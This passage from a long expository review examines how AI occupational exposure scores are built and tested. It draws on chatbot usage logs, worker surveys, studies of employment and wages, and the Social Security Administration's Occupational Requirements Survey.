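The correction may also go too far. It assumes that a score grows in proportion to the occupation's share of conversations, but observed exposure gives a task with 100,000 observations no more credit than one with 100. Dividing by ψ therefore lowers programmers' scores to offset a large share of conversations that had barely raised them. After the correction, the most exposed occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all of which are very large. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that the same correction turns a plain count of conversations into a measure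 of employment. The 93% is better read as an upper limit on the damage from platform selection than as an estimate of it.

The choice of ranking could still change which workers get retraining money. In a simulation by Yin and Ogut, $3.9 billion of a $10 billion retraining fund would go to well-paid occupations where most workers have degrees if the fund followed the platform-weighted ranking. Using the reweighted ranking would shift that money towards middle-wage jobs.

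### Why low use doesn't mean low exposure

Heavy use of AI for a task is good evidence that people find it helpful there, and usage logs provide this evidence sooner and in more detail than a survey could. They are also the best source on change within one product. Over nine months, the number of activities that made up three quarters of Copilot users' goals rose from 20 to 28. But the logs don't record whether users kept the answer, how long they spent correcting it, or whether the task took less time. Tomlinson and colleagues say their scores don't capture effects on productivity.

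A lack of use is much weaker evidence because it can have several causes. For example, Massenkoff and McCrory agree with the rating that a language model could speed up authorizing drug refills with pharmacies, but they have never observed Claude doing this task. Legal restrictions, software requirements or the need for a person to check each step could explain the gap.

Tasks in small occupations also take much longer to reach the 100-observation minimum. If workers in two occupations use Claude equally often, the occupation with a hundred times more people will produce a hundred times more conversations. Some work is also done with products the logs don't cover. Mouchel and colleagues mention legal professionals, who rely on specialist services.

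Legal support workers, a group that includes paralegals, score 0.06 on the Copilot measure, the same as agricultural workers. Mouchel and colleagues put paralegals at 0.86 on their index. The Copilot score may be low because a free chatbot's logs from 2024 would contain little of a law firm's work, regardless of how much of that work AI could do. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, the Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses the Copilot scores in its AI exposure categories. Career advisers who rely on those categories should treat a high score as informative, but look for other evidence before telling a future paralegal, based on a low score, that AI will have little effect on the job.

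## Surveys of workers

Usage logs contain conversations but seldom include the user's job. In a survey, researchers can ask workers their occupation and include people who never use AI. The data can show whether people in the same occupation do the same tasks and whether workers in occupations with high exposure scores use AI more.

### Different tasks under one occupation code

An index built on O*NET gives everyone in an occupation the same score. In *Putting Tasks to the Test*, Autor and Handel (2013) measured how much variation within occupations this hides, using the Princeton survey that the National Research Council had regarded as a pilot. Their main sample had 1,333 US workers in 241 detailed occupations. Respondents reported, among other things, the length of the longest document they usually read, how often they solved problems that took at least half an hour, and how much of the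 day they spent on short, repetitive tasks and how much on physical work.

Workers' answers correlated with their occupation at 0.60 to 0.79, depending on the question. Squaring these correlations shows that occupation accounts for 36% to 62% of the variation. But with 241 occupations and so few workers, occupation codes assigned at random would account for about 18% (240/1,332). Correcting for this lowers the range to roughly 22–54%, so for some kinds of task, most of the variation is among workers in the same occupation.

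Some of the differences in workers' answers within an occupation must be error, because people misjudge how they spend their day. But Autor and Handel found that a worker's own answers helped predict their wage even after accounting for the occupation's average answers and O*NET ratings. Random mistakes wouldn't help predict wages, so error can't be the whole explanation. The wage difference might still reflect ability as well as tasks, since employers may give harder problems to better workers.

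A newer and much larger survey supports the same conclusion. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed about 14,000 US workers the ten activities that O*NET rates as most important for their occupation and asked which ones they did. On average, they selected 4.7. Only 6.7% selected all ten, and 26.5% selected two or fewer. Some respondents probably rushed, since they were filling in an online form for about two dollars, but the result is still evidence against the idea that an occupation's task list describes each person in it.

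These differences affect any count of workers above a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 50% exposure, and workers' exposure in one occupation is normally distributed with an average of 55% and a standard deviation of 15 points. An O*NET-based index places all of these workers above the cutoff, but only about 63% of them actually are. If the occupation averages 45% instead, the index places none of them above the cutoff, although about 37% are. Whether a national total is too high or too low therefore depends on how many people work in occupations just above the cutoff and how many in those just below.

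### The dispute over the 47% figure

Frey and Osborne's 47% is the share of US workers in occupations with a probability of computerisation above 0.7. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, kept much of the approach but got 9% for the United States. They dropped the assumption that machines take over whole occupations, which gives every bookkeeper the same risk regardless of their tasks.

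They replaced it with a risk for each worker, based on the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which the OECD asks people in many countries what they do at work:

1. They gave each American respondent Frey and Osborne's probability for that person's occupation.
2. They estimated how these probabilities vary with the tasks that workers report.
3. They used the estimated relationship to predict a probability for each worker, and counted the workers at high risk.

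Many people in occupations thought to be at high risk of automation reported tasks that machines can't easily do, such as dealing with people face to face, so their predicted risk fell. The three economists give the example of bookkeeping and accounting clerks in the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016). Frey and Osborne had put the clerks' risk at 98%, although most of them do some of these tasks.

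The method's main weakness is that a statistical model tends to pull predictions towards the middle. Suppose 100 workers report identical tasks, but half are in an occupation that Frey and Osborne rated 98% and half in one they rated 30%. The model can't distinguish the two groups, so it gives all 100 workers a risk of 64%. Nobody is then above 70%, even if the workers within each occupation are all alike. The fall from 47% to 9% therefore combines real differences between workers with the model's inability to reproduce the original probabilities, and the 9% doesn't show how much is due to each.

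Broad occupational categories make the problem worse because they mix occupations with very different probabilities of automation. A later OECD study used finer categories and got a somewhat higher figure. It found that 14% of jobs in 32 countries had at least a 70% chance of automation, according to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018). All these figures still depend on expert judgments from the early 2010s about what machines could do.

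The assumption about workers within an occupation can change a headline figure fivefold, though the dispute doesn't make 9% the right number. Eloundou's team scored tasks rather than whole occupations, which deals with part of the objection, but a bookkeeper who spends the day with clients still gets the same score as one who spends it on spreadsheets.

### The same occupation in different countries

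Arntz and colleagues list several studies that applied Frey and Osborne's US probabilities to other countries and estimated that about 35% of jobs were at risk in Finland and 59% in Germany. The two estimates differ only because the countries employ different mixes of occupations.

Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, allow for differences in work between countries. They used 18 survey questions, such as how often people read manuals, give presentations, calculate prices or use e-mail. They estimated from American data how answers to these questions predict 35 of the abilities that O*NET rates for each occupation. They then applied the same formula to workers in other countries and combined the predicted abilities with Felten's scores for how closely each ability is linked to AI. The surveys cover 53 countries, and another model extends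 the results to 55 more.

For the United States, the new scores correlate at 0.91 with Felten's index across broad occupations, so using survey questions instead of O*NET's ratings changes the results little. For other countries, the results change a great deal. Workers in low-income countries are about 0.8 US standard deviations less exposed than workers in high-income ones. Differences in tasks account for about 78% of the variation between countries, and the mix of occupations accounts for the other 22%. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that studies using one score per occupation worldwide have overestimated exposure in poorer countries, especially for managers, professionals and technicians.

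This is good evidence that a manager's working day differs between rich and poor countries. The 78% figure is less secure, because the formula depends on answers meaning the same thing everywhere. A manager in Accra who rarely uses e-mail may write just as much in a messaging app. E-mail use helps predict most of the 35 abilities, so the measure partly reflects how digital a workplace is. That may also partly explain why computer use accounts for 24–45% of the variation between countries. This is sensible for some purposes, since a chatbot can't help much in an office without computers, but it mixes the conditions for adoption into a score that is supposed to describe the work.

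In the high-income countries with two rounds of the survey, exposure has risen since the early 2010s, mainly because people in the same occupations now do different work. An index that uses a single version of the task list would miss most of that rise.

### Exposure scores and reported AI use

Bick and colleagues also provide the most detailed test of whether workers use AI where, according to the indices, it could help. They surveyed about 5,000 US adults aged 18–64 online in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, and weighted the answers to match official statistics on age, education, occupation and other characteristics. Respondents typed in their job title, which software matched to an occupation code. They said whether they used generative AI for their job, and those who did marked which of their listed activities it regularly helped with.

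In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI at work. The rate by occupation ranged from 5% of animal caretakers to 87% of computer and information research scientists. Reading documents for technical information had the highest rate of any activity, at 61% of the people who do it.

The researchers then compared these rates with the published indices, using GPT-4's ratings for Eloundou's scores:

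| Index | Variation explained across occupations | Variation explained across activities |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | 53% | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ (full credit for added software) | 50% | 44% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β (half credit) | 40% | 34% |
| Webb | 23% | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, α (no credit) | 5% | 7% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 0.6% | – |

Bick and colleagues give a range of 5–53% for occupations and 7–44% for activities. The 5% figure excludes the index by Brynjolfsson's team, which predates chatbots and is almost unrelated to their use.

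Noise in the survey explains little of the remaining gap. Occupations' adoption rates correlate at about 0.82 between survey rounds, so the average of four rounds has a reliability of about 0.95, using the standard formula for repeated measurements, 4 × 0.82 / (1 + 3 × 0.82). A perfect predictor could therefore have explained about 95% of the variation. The best index explained 53%. No exposure score should be expected to reach 95%, because exposure and adoption are different things, but a score that explains about half of the variation between occupations is still informative.

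Eloundou's scores predict American use of AI better when tasks that need added software get full credit rather than half, whereas the British data from Henseke's team suggested a weight of about a third. The studies used different raters and rubrics, so they don't directly contradict each other. One likely reason for the American result is that by 2025 ordinary chatbots could do some of what the 2023 rubric had assumed would need extra software.

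A survey of Korean workers in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) gives similar evidence from outside the United States. It found that 51.8% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and that adoption was higher in occupations that scored higher on an index built by Felten's method.

#### Predicting individual workers

The scores predict AI use much less well for individual workers than for occupations. Felten's index and ζ each explain 8–9% of the variation in use between workers. A worker's exact occupation explains only 17.6%, so the scores explain about half of what any occupational score could.

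Low percentages of explained variation are normal for a yes-or-no outcome. If half of all workers were in occupations with 70% adoption and the other half in occupations with 20%, occupation would explain only about 25% of the variation, despite the 50-point gap. Still, most of the variation is between people doing similar work. The activity explains 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raises that to 44%, while adding only education, age, sex and race raises it to 13%.

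Bick and colleagues suspect that people learn to use AI for one task and then extend it to others. Workers who already used AI six months before the survey use it for about 0.4 more activities than newer users in similar jobs. Workers are also more likely to use AI for a given activity if their other activities are commonly done with AI. But this second estimate becomes too imprecise to interpret when the researchers compare only workers in the same detailed occupation, so the learning explanation is plausible but unproven.

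### Clerical work and autonomous work

Bick and colleagues fitted a straight line relating adoption to the ζ scores, then compared each occupation's actual adoption rate with the rate on the line. The predicted rates below come from that line, because Eloundou's team did not forecast adoption.

| Occupation | Actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
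| Medical secretaries | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7% | 19.5% |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 75.7% | 36.0% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs | 55.9% | 30.1% |

Their explanation starts from a simple rule. A worker uses AI for a task if the gain is larger than the cost, and the cost has three parts:

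cost = barrier attached to the task + barrier attached to the worker + whatever is particular to that worker doing that task

An exposure score estimates only the potential gain from using AI. A medical secretary might save a lot of time by having a chatbot write up patients' records, but privacy rules may forbid it, and a clinic's fixed procedures leave little room to experiment. Chief executives, by contrast, can decide for themselves how to write a speech. Bick and colleagues attribute the low use of AI in clerical jobs to confidentiality, compliance, standardized procedures and perhaps weaker technical skills, and the unexpectedly high use in some other jobs to workers' autonomy.

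The clerical pattern is convincing because several large, similar occupations all show it. AI use by activity fits the pattern too: only 8% of people who check documents for accuracy or compliance use AI for it, compared with a predicted 28%. But AI could still have a substantial effect on clerical work even if clerical workers rarely use it themselves. If a company's chatbot answers customers before they reach a representative, the representative may truthfully report using no AI.

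The evidence for autonomy is weaker. The researchers didn't measure it, and although chief executives clearly have it, shuttle drivers and laundry workers less obviously do. Adoption among laundry workers was also far above the predicted rate, at 49% compared with 21%. O*NET rates how much freedom workers have to make decisions, so a researcher could test the autonomy explanation across all occupations. The gaps could also be due to chance, because the comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents. With 20 respondents, a rate of 60.7% has a margin of error of about 21 points either way, and a list of the largest gaps will tend to include occupations with unusual samples.

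### Why surveys and chat logs disagree

Bick and colleagues used the same survey to check the chat logs. They worked out what share of all reported AI use falls on each of O*NET's 332 intermediate activities, then compared these shares with those from ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot conversations. All six pairwise correlations were below 0.4, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38. A few very large categories cause much of the disagreement:

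| Activity (shortened) | Workers whose occupation lists it | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 2.4% | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Designing computer systems or software | 11.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Gathering information | 6.6% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% |
| Directing an organization's operations | 43.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

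Correlations of this kind are sensitive to such outliers. The correlations rose to between 0.35 and 0.69 when the researchers compared only the order of the activities. The sources therefore rank the activities in a moderately similar order but differ sharply in the share of all AI use that the top few account for.

Some disagreement is inevitable because the logs measure something else. An activity's share of a company's chats depends on how many workers do it, multiplied by the proportion who use AI for it and the number of chats each use takes. If two activities have the same adoption rate, but three times as many people do one of them and it takes twice as many chats, that activity will have six times the share. The ChatGPT figures are based on messages, while the Claude and Copilot figures are based on conversations, so a user who goes back and forth over one paragraph adds more to the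 ChatGPT figures.

They attribute the problem mainly to O*NET itself, whose tasks usually join a basic activity, such as editing or analyzing data, to the purpose it serves in an occupation. One activity listed for economics professors is "Research topics in area of expertise". A professor who asks a chatbot to help analyze data is doing that, but the classifier receives only the request, not the sender's occupation. It may therefore choose "Analyze data to identify trends", which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Lawyers, managers and scientists also all edit, but their O*NET entries include editing within drafting contracts or preparing reports. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list editing separately, yet the category receives over 15% of ChatGPT's traffic.

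Gaps in O*NET's task lists matter most when researchers use the lists to turn task counts into scores for occupations. O*NET lists editing for only a few occupations, so much of the editing done by lawyers and managers counts towards those few and raises their scores. Bick and colleagues say this may distort results including the Claude-based occupational shares and the observed-exposure measure.

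Two pieces of evidence support the diagnosis. The logs overstate a few generic activities and understate many specific ones, as one would expect if a handful of categories were absorbing chats that belong elsewhere. And when earlier rounds of the survey asked about basic activities instead of O*NET's, writing was the most common use of AI, as it was in the ChatGPT data. The researchers didn't test the diagnosis directly, which would mean giving a classifier the same chats with and without the user's occupation.

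Differences in users and products must also play a part, particularly for Copilot. The researchers combined the activities into nine broad categories, which should make confusion between editing and report-writing matter much less. The ChatGPT and Claude shares then correlated at 0.94, but Copilot's still correlated at only 0.20 with the survey's and 0.04 with Claude's.

The survey's figure of 0.1% for editing is also not a better estimate of how much people edit with AI. Respondents could tick editing only if it was among the ten activities on their screen, so a lawyer whose screen didn't list it would have had to report polishing a contract with ChatGPT as something else. The survey also weights an activity the same whether someone uses AI for it every hour or every week, which makes reported use more evenly spread than actual use.

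### The limits of asking workers

Workers can report only the AI use they notice. Bick and colleagues define generative AI for respondents and name ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, but someone whose e-mail program suggests replies may not think of that as AI. The researchers therefore treat their rates of use as a lower bound. The rates could also be too high, because people who join online survey panels may be keener on new software than others of the same age and education. But the rate of ChatGPT use in earlier rounds closely matched the rate in a survey that recruited people by random home address and included those without internet access.

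Evidence from Europe also suggests that self-reports are reasonable on average. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses a 2024 survey that asked workers whether they used AI that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations. Across 303 combinations of industry and country, the share of workers who said yes correlated at 0.86 with the share of companies that reported using AI. Because this comparison uses industry averages, it can't show whether individual workers answered accurately. Even accurate yes-or-no answers show only whether workers use AI, not whether it halves the time a task takes.

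The American survey is also only partly independent of O*NET. Its question about using AI at work doesn't mention tasks, so the comparison with exposure scores across occupations uses little of O*NET beyond its occupation codes. The comparison across activities relies on O*NET for both the survey's activity lists and the exposure scores. To check that ten activities per occupation were enough, the researchers compared how common each activity was in their shortened lists and in O*NET's full lists, and found a correlation of 0.88. This shows that the short lists resemble the full ones, but it doesn't test whether O*NET accurately describes the work people do.

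## Studies of employment and wages

A study of jobs never tests an AI exposure index alone, so its results don't easily show whether the index is valid. This is true whether or not occupations with high scores lose jobs after AI arrives.

In most studies, researchers sort occupations by exposure score, often into five equal groups, and compare how employment changed in each group after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They use the change in less exposed occupations as an estimate of what would have happened to the exposed ones without AI. If employment fell by 4% in the exposed occupations and grew by 3% in the less exposed ones, the estimated effect is −7 percentage points.

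### Three assumptions behind one estimate

Reading the −7 as support for the index assumes that the index ranks occupations correctly, that both groups would have followed the same path without AI, and that exposure reduces employment. The estimate tests all three assumptions together, so a poor index could produce −7 if its high-scoring occupations had overhired in 2021 and were now shrinking, and a good index could produce 0 if employers used the time saved to serve more customers.

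A model by Acemoglu and colleagues shows how little theory says about the sign. It assumes that AI replaces workers completely in the tasks it can do. The percentage change in a workplace's employment, leaving out AI specialists, is then

change = exposure × (−1 + (ε × ρ − 1) × π)

Here ε is how strongly customers respond to prices, ρ is how much of a cost saving the business passes on to them, and π is how much AI cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over. The −1 is the direct loss of work, and the rest is the extra work from selling more at lower prices.

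Suppose 20% of a workplace's tasks are exposed, AI makes them 25% cheaper, and the business passes on the whole saving (ρ = 1). Employment falls by 15% if ε is 2, doesn't change if ε is 5, and grows by 10% if ε is 7. An exposure index measures only the first term, so even a perfect index can't show which of the three results will occur.

### Three indices and one set of job advertisements

Acemoglu and colleagues also compared three indices, using nearly all US online job advertisements for 2007 and 2010–2018. They calculated each workplace's exposure under each index from the occupations it was hiring for in 2010–2012. They excluded information technology and professional services because businesses in those sectors often sell AI rather than use it.

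| | Felten's index | Webb's index | Suitability for machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed workplaces advertised for more AI specialists | Yes | Yes | Less clearly |
| They changed the skills they asked for | Yes | Yes | To a lesser extent |
| They cut other hiring | Yes, in every version of the analysis | Yes, in most versions | No |

The machine-learning scores alone would have shown no fall in hiring. The team gave more weight to the other two indices, Webb's and Felten's, because they better predicted which workplaces would advertise for AI specialists. This was reasonable, since such advertising is much closer to what an exposure index measures than total hiring is. Their agreement on hiring is also more informative than usual, because Rai found almost no correlation between Webb's index and a later version of Felten's.

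When the researchers looked at whole occupations and industries instead of workplaces, they found no relationship between exposure and employment or wages. They concluded that AI was still too small to have a visible effect on the US labor market. The paper's employment results therefore give conflicting evidence on the validity of Felten's index, supporting it at the workplace level but not across occupations and industries.

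### Young workers in payroll records

The most prominent result since ChatGPT comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from the payroll company ADP and measures exposure mainly with Eloundou's β scores as rated by GPT-4. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the least exposed, after controlling for shocks to each firm. Employment of experienced workers was stable.

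The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* gives a gap of 19%, but calculates it differently. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since 0.89 / 1.10 is 0.81, young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. The gap comes from less hiring rather than more departures. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall, so the researchers see no sign of widespread job losses.

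The within-firm comparison behind the earlier headline has proved less stable. In August 2025 it showed a fall of about 11% for young workers in the most exposed fifth. The same method and sample rules now give a statistically insignificant fall of about 5%, while the estimate for the second most exposed fifth has stayed between 10% and 12%. If the scores ranked occupations correctly and job losses rose with exposure, the top fifth should show the larger fall. Both estimates are imprecise, so this is only weak evidence against the scores. But part of the change comes from how the team linked payroll records to exposure scores. ADP has no job title for about 30% of its sample, and the revision fills many of these gaps from workers' other records and uses a better crosswalk.

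#### Alternative indices and controls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reached the same conclusion when they repeated their analysis with the machine-learning suitability scores, Felten's index, its language and image versions, and the Copilot scores. With each of them, employment of young workers fell by 10–13% in the most exposed fifth and grew in the least exposed groups.

Changing the comparison matters more. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points:

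| Characteristics of the occupation held constant | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for education cuts the estimate by at least half, and with all three controls neither estimate is statistically significant. The three economists say education could be a rival explanation, for example if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' skills. It could also be how AI has its effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. They treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range. The data can't show which end is closer to the truth, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth is more than 35% graduates.

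The result is also much weaker in the American Community Survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the top and bottom fifths was −2.2 points in the survey (95% interval −5.5 to +1.1) and −13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources agree for professional, information and financial services (−21 and −23 points). But in education, health and public administration, young workers in exposed occupations did about 25 points better in the survey than in the payroll data. The Census Bureau changed the survey's weights in 2024, which explains some of the difference. Both sources use the same exposure scores, so they disagree because of whose employment they describe.

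### Studies based on household surveys

Eckhardt and Goldschlag looked for effects of AI exposure on unemployment, leaving the labor force, changing occupation and industry employment. Using Felten's index, they found that the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 percentage points for the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were no more likely than before to move to less exposed occupations.

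They repeated the work with four other measures: Webb's index, Eloundou's human and GPT-4 scores, and a similar score by Eisfeldt and colleagues. The results were broadly the same, except with the two measures rated by language models. Unemployment rose slightly more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else when they used the GPT-4 scores (0.2 points) or Eisfeldt's (0.3 points). Eloundou's human scores, which use the same rubric and tasks as the GPT-4 scores, showed no detectable rise. The choice of rater mattered here too, although a gap of 0.2 points is small.

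A study using another index found a much larger effect. According to Lund and colleagues, Dominski and Lee (2025) built exposure scores that they update as AI advances from narrow machine learning to agents. Between the months around the start of 2023 and those around the start of 2025, they found that 10 more points of exposure was associated with 5.6 to 8.5 points less employment and 0.31 fewer hours a week in the main job. Like Eckhardt and Goldschlag, they used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate, but with a different index and different methods. If their estimate is right, an occupation 50 points more exposed than another would have lost 28 to 43 points of employment relative to it in two years. No drop of that size appears in the ADP records for workers of all ages, so the estimate is probably too large.

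Equitable Growth describes a Yale Budget Lab analysis that found no evidence that language models had affected US employment or wages, but made this conclusion conditional on being able to separate AI from other shocks. The Lab's figures depend on the exposure scores it uses. Yin and Ogut recalculated one figure from its 2025 work, the share of employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The share was 16.4% originally, 30.3% with the first release of consumer Claude data, and 36.4% with a later one. The choice of scores changes who counts as exposed, but the recalculation doesn't show that employment in the new group has fallen.

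### Decline before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026, revised in October) challenges the design. Morgan Frank also led the study in which 13 scores together predicted unemployment risk. The new paper uses unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 and averages Eloundou's scores within the 22 major occupational groups, with results from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computing.

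Unemployment risk is normally lower in exposed occupations, but this advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. A statistical procedure that picks the dates at which a trend changed detected a break in April 2022 at every level of exposure. The more exposed groups had a second break in spring 2023, after which their risk leveled off or fell.

The researchers suggest several causes, including the end of a hiring boom in technology, a tax change that made software development more expensive, and higher interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. In a regression that did not account for how exposed occupations respond to interest rates, unemployment risk after ChatGPT rose about 82% more in a fully exposed occupation than in an unexposed one. When the researchers accounted for that response, the estimate became negative and statistically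 insignificant.

This is good evidence that November 2022 is a poor dividing line, but it doesn't rule out an effect of AI. Interest rates were above 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's release, so the regression can barely distinguish high rates from the period after ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have found the cause.

They also checked Felten's scores and two measures based on Claude use, which gave the same timing. Averaging within 22 groups weakens this check because it removes many of the differences between indices. Indices disagree about occupations such as court reporters and paralegals, but any index that gives desk work high scores will put the computing group near the top and construction near the bottom.

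#### Reconciling the two accounts

The payroll study and the unemployment study cover partly different people. Recent graduates who have never had a job often can't claim unemployment insurance, so a fall in entry-level hiring would hardly appear in the claims data. Frank and colleagues therefore also analyzed LinkedIn profiles. They found that, even before ChatGPT came out, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were entering highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. These graduates were also less likely to get well-paid jobs, and the pattern was, if anything, clearer across pay levels than across exposure levels. These results are at least as consistent with a generally weak job market for graduates as with an effect of AI.

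*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the Stanford economists' February 2026 reply to the interest-rate argument, argues that rates are a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Holding sensitivity to interest rates constant barely changes their estimate, as the table of controls shows. But they measured sensitivity from events before 2020 that mainly affected goods-producing industries, so the control may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Their stronger argument is that a simple return to normal should have ended by November 2022, when the gap was back to its pre-pandemic level. The gap has instead kept widening for more than three years, including after interest rates began to fall. According to Equitable Growth, the economists accept that the declines before 2024 probably had macroeconomic causes.

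### Wages

Pay is no better as a test of an index, because in theory exposure could also either raise or lower it. The revised payroll study cites a theory by David Autor and Neil Thompson in which the effect on pay depends on which tasks a technology takes over. If it removes the easy tasks, the remaining workers do harder work and may earn more, even if there are fewer of them. If it removes the expert tasks, pay may fall.

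The evidence on wages is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found little difference in base salaries by exposure, but their data exclude bonuses and equity, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Frank and colleagues found that new graduates still earned more in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but the advantage was about 70% smaller than before. They used salary estimates from a commercial model and could not check them against actual pay. Their paper also cites a July 2026 Danish study that found almost universal chatbot use in workplaces that supported it, but no measurable effect on earnings.

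*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of schooling, experience and generative AI, uses Felten's index, repeats its estimates with Eloundou's, and identifies the results that depend on the choice of index. It also notes that Felten's 2021 index could not have been fitted to what happened after ChatGPT. Scores built from recent usage records lack this advantage.

### Why a null result doesn't refute an index

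An index of technical potential could be right about medical secretaries even if no clinic let them use a chatbot. To show that it was wrong, researchers would need evidence about the work itself, such as timed trials.

Null results are also often imprecise. In a typical month, the Current Population Survey includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. Estimates of their employment commonly change by 20% or more from month to month, so a large fall could easily go unnoticed. In Eckhardt and Goldschlag's study, only about 9% of businesses said they used AI to produce goods or services, so there may not yet have been much effect to detect.

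A null result counts against using the scores to forecast job losses. If adoption keeps rising and good data on individual workers keep showing no effect, as in Denmark, the case for using exposure scores to decide who needs retraining will weaken, even if the scores are accurate.

### Why a strong association doesn't confirm one

In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the machine-learning suitability scores explained only 0.6% of the variation between occupations in the use of generative AI. Yet the payroll study's own checks found that employment also fell by at least 10% among young workers in the top fifth of that index. A fall in young workers' employment in the occupations an index ranks highest is therefore poor evidence that the index is valid. The indices may all be identifying the same broad group of office jobs, where young workers have fared badly in recent years for several reasons.

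A larger association with employment or wages is also not a reliable sign that a set of exposure scores is better. Estimates have changed sign when researchers used a different language model as the rater, and they have varied depending on which chatbot company supplied the usage records.

Employment outcomes are more useful as evidence when a theory predicts a pattern that rival explanations don't. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested one such prediction with Claude records, which distinguish conversations where people hand over a task from those where they work on it with Claude. Their regression included both kinds of use and total use. Among workers aged 22 to 25, each additional standard deviation of handing over tasks was associated with about 10% lower employment, while the other two measures had no significant association. The association with handing over tasks weakened with age.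 A general slump in graduate hiring wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, so it is better evidence of an AI effect than the overall gap. But the measure has the limitations of one company's logs, and it shows no handing over in more than a fifth of the occupations with enough conversations to measure. The result also supports a distinction between handing over tasks and working on them with AI, which Eloundou's scores were not designed to make.

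## Designs for a purpose-built measure

Employment data can't show whether an exposure score is accurate for a task, so a better score has to start from better information about the work. US officials faced a similar problem when they needed job data for disability decisions. They judged O*NET unsuitable and paid for a new survey.

### The disability precedent

The Social Security Administration pays disability benefits to people who can't do their previous job or any other kind of work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy. To apply this test, its staff need to know what jobs demand of people. They relied on the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, and in 1999, after O*NET had replaced the dictionary, the agency told them not to use O*NET for these decisions. The National Research Council examined the objections in its 2010 review:

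- O*NET rates general abilities, while the agency's staff assess particular movements. "Static strength", for example, covers lifting, pushing, pulling and carrying with the hand, arm, back, shoulder or leg. Staff need to know whether a job involves lifting 20 pounds.
- The rating scales leave gaps. On the scale for a steady arm and hand, lighting a candle is level 2 and threading a needle is level 4. If an occupation scores 3, nobody can tell whether it suits someone who can light a candle but can't thread a needle.
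- It is unclear whether a rating describes the typical task or the hardest one.
- Analysts rate abilities from written descriptions without watching anyone work, which makes the ratings easier to challenge in court.
- The occupations are broad. An agency official showed the council 553 dictionary titles, with very different physical demands and schooling, that she said fell into a single O*NET occupation for production workers' helpers.

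The council thought O*NET might still be able to inform disability decisions if it were considerably modified. O*NET's items on eyesight were almost the same as the agency's, and researchers commissioned by the agency had concluded in 2003 that the agency could use an adapted, legally defensible version. The council also worried about taxpayers funding two parallel systems, and recommended a joint task force. But the agency chose a separate system, as its own advisory panel had recommended in September 2009.

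#### The Occupational Requirements Survey

According to the Social Security Administration's *Occupational Information System (OIS) Project*, the agency signed an agreement with the Bureau of Labor Statistics in July 2012. The bureau adapted an existing survey of pay and benefits, tested the new questions for three years, and began full collection in fiscal year 2015. In the resulting Occupational Requirements Survey, which is voluntary, employers describe the physical demands, surroundings, required training and mental demands of a sample of their jobs.

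In the first wave, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sampled in two stages and gave larger occupations a better chance of selection at each stage. This left too few observations to publish estimates for small occupations (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024). The second wave ran for five years instead of three, and its full results came out in 2024.

The survey takes little of employers' time. PolicyRisk's *Labor's Job Survey to Fine-Tune Social Security Disability Calls* reports an official estimate of 6,153 respondents and 5,498 hours a year, a little under an hour each. But the whole project has been expensive. The Congressional Research Service puts the agency's spending commitments at over $300 million between fiscal years 2012 and 2024, or about $23 million a year.

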